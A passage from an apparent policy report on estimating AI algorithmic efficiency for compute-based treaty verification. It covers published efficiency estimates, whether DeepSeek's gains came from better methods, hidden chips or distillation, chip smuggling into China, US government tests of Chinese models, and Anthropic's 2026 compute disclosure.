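To find k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differ in compute but share the same methods and data. They had three such families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. They could then work out b for every other model with a compute estimate. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

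e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

Because k sits inside an exponent, a modest error in it changes the answer a great deal. The result depends heavily on which family sets k:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it, so their full range is 1 to 50. The central estimate also depends on other choices, and rises from sixfold to ninefold if they follow the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable ones. A regression of capability on compute and release date together gives 20, but newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so a regression cannot easily separate their effects.

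They also checked the estimate directly, without using k. For each narrow band of capability, they found the first model to reach it, then later models in the same band that had used less compute than any before. Across ten overlapping bands, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10.

Comparing models from different developers can mistake a gap between the developers for progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that were a monthly rate of progress, training would become 5¹², or about 244 million, times more efficient in a year. The gap arose because OpenAI and xAI had different methods that summer.

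### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The highest figure comes from the direct method. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher took models from 2023 to 2025, with compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was 16 times a year and a weighted average was 57, which the title rounds to 60. Scher's forecast is lower, at 20 times a year.

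In February 2026 Anson Ho, lead author of both Epoch AI studies, reviewed the published figures in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess was that efficiency grows tenfold a year with post-training included, though Ho added that this guess might change from day to day. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) got about 3.5 times a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, near the bottom of the published range. They measured capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete.

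| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of tasks | 3.5× | 2–40× (95%, as Ho lists it) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, using k | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, direct check | 10× | 2–400× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
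| MIRI, 2025 | Index levels, median and weighted average | 16× and 57× | 2–200× (80%, around Scher's forecast of 20×) |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of capability level. Scher's estimates of the efficiency gain range from 2 times a year at level 50 of the index to 30,000 times a year at level 45. The line for level 45 starts with Grok 3, a very large run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. The line for level 50 is fitted to two models released five weeks apart. When Scher left out Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16. The median is therefore the better figure to use from this study.

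Unlike the earlier work, Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce, with less compute, a capability that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is how much better methods raise the highest capability achievable with a given amount of compute. Catching up is probably faster, because followers know that the goal is reachable, may know how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. A treaty that tries to keep an existing capability from spreading must account for the catch-up rate. One that stops everybody at today's frontier depends more on the frontier rate, which is harder to measure because nobody can observe what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute.

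Distillation raises the catch-up rate because researchers count the compute used to train the new model but usually ignore the compute used to train its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate. Including them changed the figure from 6 to 5, so the choice seems to matter little there, although laboratories often don't disclose which models they distilled. Scher includes them, reasoning that followers will use whatever models exist, and this is the right choice for a covert project that can access a stronger model's outputs.

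Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing capability on benchmarks that leading laboratories report with capability on benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But with k at 0.168, doubling training compute also raises capability by about 0.12 units, so even slight tuning could distort a comparison between two states.

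Finally, higher running costs offset some of the saving in training. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 40 times a year. But it reasons at length before it answers, which makes it more expensive to run than the older, larger model. Scher thinks running costs are usually too small to stop a malicious user. That is fair for a single task, but less so for a state that wants to run thousands of copies.

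### Gains that appear only at large scale

If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Two possible explanations are that training data improved and that some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the second explanation by experiment. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements gave a gain of less than 10-fold, and adding published estimates for other innovations kept the total below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

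They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older architecture, at several sizes. The Transformer needed 8 times less compute to reach one level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one, which takes a larger run. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the advantage is 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing model size against data, adds a factor of 3.7 at that size and less in smaller runs. The total gain from all the changes is about 3,360-fold, and these two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total is only about 20-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the apparent stream of new algorithms may have been largely a few old ones that helped more as runs grew.

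A single efficiency factor in the formula for effective compute would then be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme alternative in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 1,000 and T is 10, the developer gets a multiplier of 10, and the algorithms' remaining quality adds nothing until the developer has more chips to train with.

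This matters for estimating what a small covert cluster can do. Suppose a large laboratory repeats the earlier 90-day run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, while a hidden site trains in the same way on 1,000 and performs 3.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose also that a new method makes the laboratory 10 times as efficient. The total efficiency gains estimated by Gundlach and colleagues grow by a factor of about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in compute. If the new method behaves the same way, it makes the hidden site only 1.9 times as efficient. The laboratory's lead in effective compute then grows from 100-fold to about 530-fold, and an inspector who assumed the hidden site had the laboratory's efficiency would overestimate the site's effective compute by a factor of about 5.

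This is only some comfort, because "small" in these experiments means very small. One H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 25 seconds, and sixteen H100s, the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about 24 days. A covert project would therefore get nearly all the large-scale gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified. It would be at a disadvantage only with newer methods that need still larger runs, and nobody has published a measurement of how many such methods exist. The refinements to the Transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested.

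Ho points out that the extrapolation also reaches about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which did not test better data or post-training. The total has halved since an earlier version of the paper, which put it at 6,930. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the earlier figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the pattern may also have arisen because developers' compute was growing, so they looked for methods that work at large scale. Researchers with only a small hidden cluster would look for methods that work at small scale.

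Any treaty that refers to efficiency would need to specify both a reference method and a training run size. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word. As training runs grow, these models' advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2, which implies no progress.

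### What benchmarks can reveal about one rival

A government usually wants to know how efficient one particular rival is. The second Epoch AI formula can give an answer for a single model:

**relative efficiency = e^((b of the rival's model − b of the reference model) / k)**

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, and Grok 4 has 2.51. GPT-5 used about a fifth as much compute, so it is about 12 times as efficient. The other values of k from the LLaMA families give estimates between 10 and 16. When two models are close in capability, uncertainty in k affects the estimate much less than it affects the yearly rate.

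The compute figure is the least reliable input. Epoch AI grades its compute figures as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, according to its *Estimation*. If one of the two compute figures were wrong by a factor of 10, the answer could be anything from 1.2 to 120. When a developer discloses very little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. Those estimates can't be used to measure efficiency because they already assume that the developer has ordinary efficiency, and Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from this kind of analysis.

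One model may not represent its developer either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare developers. It covers 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and explains their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by training compute, release period and developer. It attributes the remaining variation to the individual models. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently.

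Those figures are less precise than they look. The standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 8 for DeepSeek. For OpenAI, the central estimate is about 10 and the interval runs from 0.2 to 550, so the data cannot show whether OpenAI is more or less efficient than a small developer. Mertens and colleagues had to take compute estimates for large closed models from a single outside website, and they left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use when answering. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on synthetic data, probably account for much of its high figure. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

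The study gives some support to counting chips. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance, mainly because the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. But a treaty that capped compute would remove most of the variation in compute, and methods would explain a larger share of the remaining differences in performance. Methods already matter a great deal below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold.

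These estimates depend on models that developers choose to release. A released model with a reliable compute figure shows the minimum efficiency of its developer's best methods, but that minimum goes out of date as methods improve. If methods improve tenfold a year, a developer whose latest public model is six months old may be about 3 times as efficient as that model suggests. Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year gives a factor of 1.4 to 7.

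Benchmarks might still give warning when AI progress accelerates. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months, but their test also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. The test needs a steady supply of new public models. If a state trains its best model in secret, that model is missing from the data, and the index continues along its old trend.

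## DeepSeek and the choice between better methods and hidden chips

To estimate a developer's efficiency, outsiders compare a model's capabilities with the compute that went into it. If the compute figure is wrong, so is the estimate. When a state with few declared chips produces a strong model, its developers may have better methods, have used undeclared chips, or have trained on the outputs of a rival's model (distillation). Statisticians call this an identification problem, because several combinations of causes fit the same observations.

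The arithmetic is simple:

**apparent efficiency = efficiency of own methods × (actual compute ÷ declared compute) × gain from distillation**

Distillation counts as part of algorithmic efficiency in the earlier formula. It gets its own factor here because it depends on access to somebody else's model. Suppose a model looks 12 times as efficient as the reference method. Every row of this table would produce that result:

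| Explanation | Own methods | Actual ÷ declared compute | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden chips | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| A mixture | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If a state's model is stronger than its declared chips should allow, its treaty partners would want to respond differently depending on whether the cause is better methods, hidden chips or distillation. Better methods multiply the output of every chip the state owns, now and later, so the partners might ask for a lower cap. If the state has hidden chips, the partners need more inspectors, and the discrepancy disappears once the inspectors find the chips. A state that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so blocking its access to one would slow it down. It would also probably struggle to get far ahead of the model it copies.

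### Checking DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls. The H800 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before the United States banned their sale in October 2023. DeepSeek used less than 2% of that number, so it could have trained the model entirely on legally sold chips.

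DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours in total. Pretraining took 2.664 million of them, a stage that taught the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Anyone can check the pretraining figure against the size of the model and the amount of text. Each weight needs about six operations for each token (a word or part of a word), two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

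6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion useful operations a second. That is 35% utilisation if the H800 has the same 16-bit rating as the H100, 989 trillion operations a second. Dividing by all 2.788 million chip-hours gives 33%, but that total includes later stages, which used text outside the 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, and pretraining utilisation is 17% when measured against the chip's 8-bit rating.

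The reported hours are therefore physically possible. At full 8-bit speed, the same job would have taken about 460,000 chip-hours, roughly a sixth of what DeepSeek reported. 2,048 chips would need about 54 days to run 2.664 million chip-hours, which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took less than two months. But an analyst who used all 671 billion weights in the calculation would find each chip running at three times its maximum 8-bit speed, and might wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had hidden most of its chips.

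Consistent figures can still be false, because anyone inventing them would make sure they matched. Outsiders can confirm the number of active weights, since DeepSeek published the model, but they can't confirm the number of tokens. The known model size still limits how much pretraining compute DeepSeek could have hidden, because any extra would have to come from processing more text. If DeepSeek had used 12 times the compute, it would have needed 178 trillion tokens, or many more passes over the same text, which help less each time. A twofold understatement is much easier to believe, as it would take 30 trillion tokens and a second cluster.

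### What the 2.788 million hours leave out

DeepSeek's total of chip-hours excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove one component to see how much it helped. It would also exclude any failed attempts before the final run. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during the final run. The widely quoted $5.6 million is the cost of renting chips for the counted hours, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. It does not show how many chips the company owned or how much it spent on finding its methods.

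During post-training, DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from one of its own R1 models. The three listed stages also omit the training of that teacher model. All of V3's post-training took 0.2% of the reported hours, so an inspector who monitored only chip-hours would hardly have noticed the stage in which V3 acquired some of its reasoning ability, whether the teacher belonged to DeepSeek or to a competitor.

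Anyone estimating DeepSeek's chip holdings needs to know about the omitted experiments, which may have used more compute than the final run. They don't affect estimates of how quickly a state could repeat the work, because a state that already has the methods needs only to repeat the final run, which in this case would take 2,048 chips about two months.

DeepSeek attributes the low cost to multi-head latent attention, the DeepSeekMoE architecture, load balancing without an auxiliary loss, multi-token prediction, 8-bit mixed-precision training and a scheduling algorithm called DualPipe. It described these methods publicly, so other laboratories could try them, and their results would be the best available test of the "better methods" explanation. The comparison of developers by Mertens and colleagues is too imprecise to show whether better methods or hidden chips explain the low cost.

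In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), a US congressional committee on competition with China, wrote that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek achieve major gains in training efficiency. It quoted a statement in Nvidia's records that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same words appear in the abstract of DeepSeek's report, published 13 months before the letter. The records also share a phrase about the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" with the report's introduction, so Nvidia's staff may have copied both. The records are good evidence that Nvidia engineers worked with DeepSeek, but weak evidence that anyone at Nvidia independently measured the training run.

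V3's final training run was probably about as large as DeepSeek reported. The reported chip-hours are plausible, the size of the published model limits how much pretraining could have gone unreported, and the company had a legal way to get the chips. This reasoning is weaker for its later models.

### Claims about DeepSeek's later chips

The House committee's letter repeats a charge from its April 2025 report that DeepSeek runs on Nvidia chips restricted from export to China. H800s bought legally before the ban also fit that description, so the charge does not show that DeepSeek smuggled chips.

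Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises a more specific report from December 2025, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. The smugglers allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited until the server suppliers had inspected them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. The Decoder adds that they reportedly preferred eight-chip servers, which are easier to move. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers" but would follow up on any tips. If the account is right, a single inspection did not prevent the smuggling, because the chips were moved afterwards.

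In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official made a similar claim. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would remove technical traces of the chips before release. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. The Chinese embassy in Washington neither confirmed nor denied the claim, but said Beijing opposed the "expansive use of export controls" and the politicisation of trade and technology.

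If the official was right, an outsider would have to check the type of chip before trusting a chip-hour figure. ChinaTalk estimates that a B200, a common Blackwell chip, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. A developer that reported the correct number of hours but called its B200s H800s would understate its compute, making its methods appear about 2.5 times as efficient as they were.

### How many chips China has

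Estimates for the whole country are uncertain even before anyone considers methods. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up four sources of compute:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
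| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the compute that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. The largest item would also cause trouble for a treaty, because inspectors would count a data centre in Malaysia as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rented every chip in it.

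Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the compute in the country. The estimate combines two methods, one for chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and one for chips on sale in China.

For the first, the researchers listed public allegations covering about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nine tenths of this. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres. The researchers then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed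 that journalists and authorities had detected 10 to 80% of the smuggling, most likely about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was 530,000 H100e.

The second method was to multiply the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporting suggested that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, the estimate came to 700,000 chips.

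The combined range is narrower than either method's own because averaging cancels errors to the extent that they are independent. The two methods share some cases and news reports, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the combined range. A single case can also change the result. ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro indictment became public.

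None of this helps to explain DeepSeek-V3, because its reported training run was small enough to have come from almost any part of China's stock. A single cluster of 290,000 H100e could repeat the entire run in about ten hours, and one of 660,000 could do so in about four. National totals are more useful for estimating how many experiments and very large runs Chinese companies have the compute for, and how much hardware a treaty's first declaration might miss. The effect of that missed hardware on breakout time depends on both its quantity and the methods used on it.

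### Accusations of distillation

The official who told Reuters about the Blackwells also said DeepSeek's model had probably relied on distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar allegations. The official did not estimate how much the chips and the distillation had each contributed to the model.

This happened again in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote in a post that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that he also alleged in the post that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching US models to avoid detection, and had used servers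 with banned GB300 chips in Thailand. Forkast noted that Anthropic had earlier complained publicly of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Distillation in general is widespread, as DeepSeek's open use of R1 to train V3 shows, but the dispute is about copying a competitor's model without permission.

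The release dates probably limit how much Moonshot could have gained from Fable. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) puts the release of Fable 5 in June, and K3 came out on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had at most six and a half weeks to collect and use Fable's outputs. Given K3's size, its pretraining had almost certainly begun by the time Fable was released, so Fable probably affected only the later stages of training. Those stages can still matter a great deal, and Moonshot could have spent longer copying older models.

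Anthropic can see how many queries came from suspicious accounts and what its model answered, but not which answers Moonshot trained on or how much they helped. To measure the gain, someone would have to train K3 again without those answers, and only Moonshot could do that. The last factor in the formula would therefore remain unknown even with perfect query logs.

### How the US government tests Chinese models

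A model's capability is easier to measure than the methods or chips behind it. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began publishing tests of Chinese models in 2025. It found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In November 2025, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American models.

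CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks from five fields. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It ran the model on cloud servers under its own control, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure the setup worked. To combine the results, CAISI used a simpler version of the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. Six of the nine benchmarks show the pattern:

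| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
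| CAISI's overall score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

A gap of 400 points in the overall score means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with models only two months old. The table shows how both could report honest scores. V4 is close to or ahead of Opus 4.6 in the first three rows, but 14 to 17 points behind in the last three. DeepSeek's report does not include those last three benchmarks, and outsiders have had little or no access to the tasks in two of them. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, or V4 may be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

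The eight-month figure is best treated as approximate. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, but hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so those two tests determined two fifths of the result. It also estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Other researchers cannot repeat the PortBench test because CAISI has not published it. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so Beijing has reason to distrust its measurements of how far behind China is.

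Later tests found smaller gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, had similar overall capability to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February. Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6. Small choices in testing also affected the results, as GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower until CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai.

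Kimi K3 caused the sharpest disagreement. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding comparison by the evaluator Arena, and Axios wrote that it had upset earlier estimates of a 6-to-12-month lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 12 of 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own results on which K3 outperformed Fable 5, and 19 on which it outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol.

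The latest government test, from July 2026, gave less favorable results. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which is running its own code on the target. The best American models did so on about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers ran only some of their evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall hacking score for K3 comes from a single benchmark.

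Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, used this assessment to question Moonshot's claim of parity in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). But a hacking test cannot refute a claim about general ability. The result may be a sign of distillation, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so anyone copying their answers would collect few good examples of attacks. The testers switched off some of those safeguards when testing the American models. A model trained by distillation would then look strong in general and weak at hacking, as K3 does, but so would a model whose developers had never concentrated on hacking.

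None of these tests includes a figure for training compute, so they do not solve the identification problem. An eight-month lag suggests excellent methods if DeepSeek used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, but poor ones if it used the same amount.

### Why a released model gives only a minimum

A laboratory can do at least what its released model can do. Developers choose what to release, so the model's test scores don't show whether the laboratory can do more.

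Suppose a company removes material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse, and its model then does worse on hacking tests. An outsider who tests the released model cannot tell from the lower score that the company knows how to reach a higher one. The company would probably keep the removed material, and a government could ask the company to train a version that includes it.

A state preparing to break a treaty could weaken its public models in the same way and call it a safety measure. Inspectors would find it hard to object, since they would normally want a developer to remove dangerous material.

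Delaying a release has a similar effect. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks. For a time, then, the company had a better model than the one outsiders could download and examine. American companies also have unreleased models, so the lag between public models may be longer or shorter than the lag between laboratories.

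Even the public lag depends on the measure. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its four-month figure from a Mozilla report. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says K3.1 Pro, a later Moonshot model, took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a closed American model. The same article puts it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a different index.

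A released model sets a minimum for its developer's training efficiency only if the compute figure is correct. If the developer hid half of the compute it used, its methods look twice as efficient as they are. Hidden models make the methods look worse than they are, so an outsider who suspects both hidden chips and hidden models cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### What intelligence agencies could add

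Spies might learn what tests cannot show, but some of the three explanations are easier for them to confirm than others. Smuggling involves brokers, shipping companies, customs officers and landlords, any of whom might talk or leave records. Distillation requires contact with the rival's servers, while a better training method can be known to only a few researchers in one building.

Intercepted communications should therefore be most useful for finding chips. Orders for servers, electricity contracts and payments to foreign cloud companies could reveal a cluster that satellites had missed. Intercepts would reveal less about methods, unless researchers discussed results over an insecure channel. A covert project would try to prevent this by keeping its work on an isolated network.

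A human source inside the laboratory could help much more. Someone with access to the training logs could report the chip type, the hours and the loss curve, which would help greatly to separate the contribution of compute from that of efficiency. A source could also describe the method, which the receiving state could then test on its own chips, as it could not with a rumour about a hidden building. The state would need a fairly large run to be sure, because there is evidence that some methods help more at larger scale.

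Such a source is hard to recruit. It is also easy to overrate, because each researcher may know only one part of the training process and may exaggerate its importance. Genuine documents can also mislead, as Iran's centrifuge logbooks apparently did. A state that steals a training method to measure it can also use it, so the other side will see the operation as industrial espionage, whatever its purpose.

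Researchers' movements are easier to follow. If several training specialists stop publishing, leave their companies and move to the same city, a secret project may have begun there. That is a reason to look for chips nearby, but it doesn't show how efficient the project's training is. Researchers who change employers openly take methods with them, which narrows the gap between laboratories. A state that wanted to keep a secret advantage would try to stop its researchers from leaving, but the restrictions might attract attention.

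Suppliers can provide information about a developer's training without any spying. Nvidia's engineers worked closely enough with DeepSeek to learn something about how it trained, and a congressional committee later obtained Nvidia's records. But a developer can end such a relationship. Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reports that DeepSeek kept a new model from both Nvidia and AMD, for reasons Reuters could not establish.

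Governments also have difficulty using what they learn. Neither Kratsios nor the official who spoke to Reuters published any evidence, perhaps because doing so would have exposed a source. Allies had to take their word for it, and China could deny the claims without consequence. Under a treaty, such secret information would be most useful for deciding which site to inspect next, because inspectors could then collect evidence that both sides could examine. Inspectors could confirm a hidden cluster this way, but to confirm a hidden training method they would need access to the code, the kind of access states are least willing to give.

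## Claude models trained with less compute than outsiders thought

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many of these took considerably less, and some had advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, gave the figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), alongside a curve of Anthropic's pretraining losses. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point on X that day, adding that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind Claude.

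About 32,500 H100s perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Renting them for that long would cost around $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own costs.

Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to rapid improvements in algorithms. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he also thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

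### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its 2026 models, but did not name them or give a total for any of them. It also did not explain which new algorithms it had used or how much each had helped, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 noted in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). McCandlish wrote that laboratories keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, and that revealing even this much would disadvantage Anthropic.

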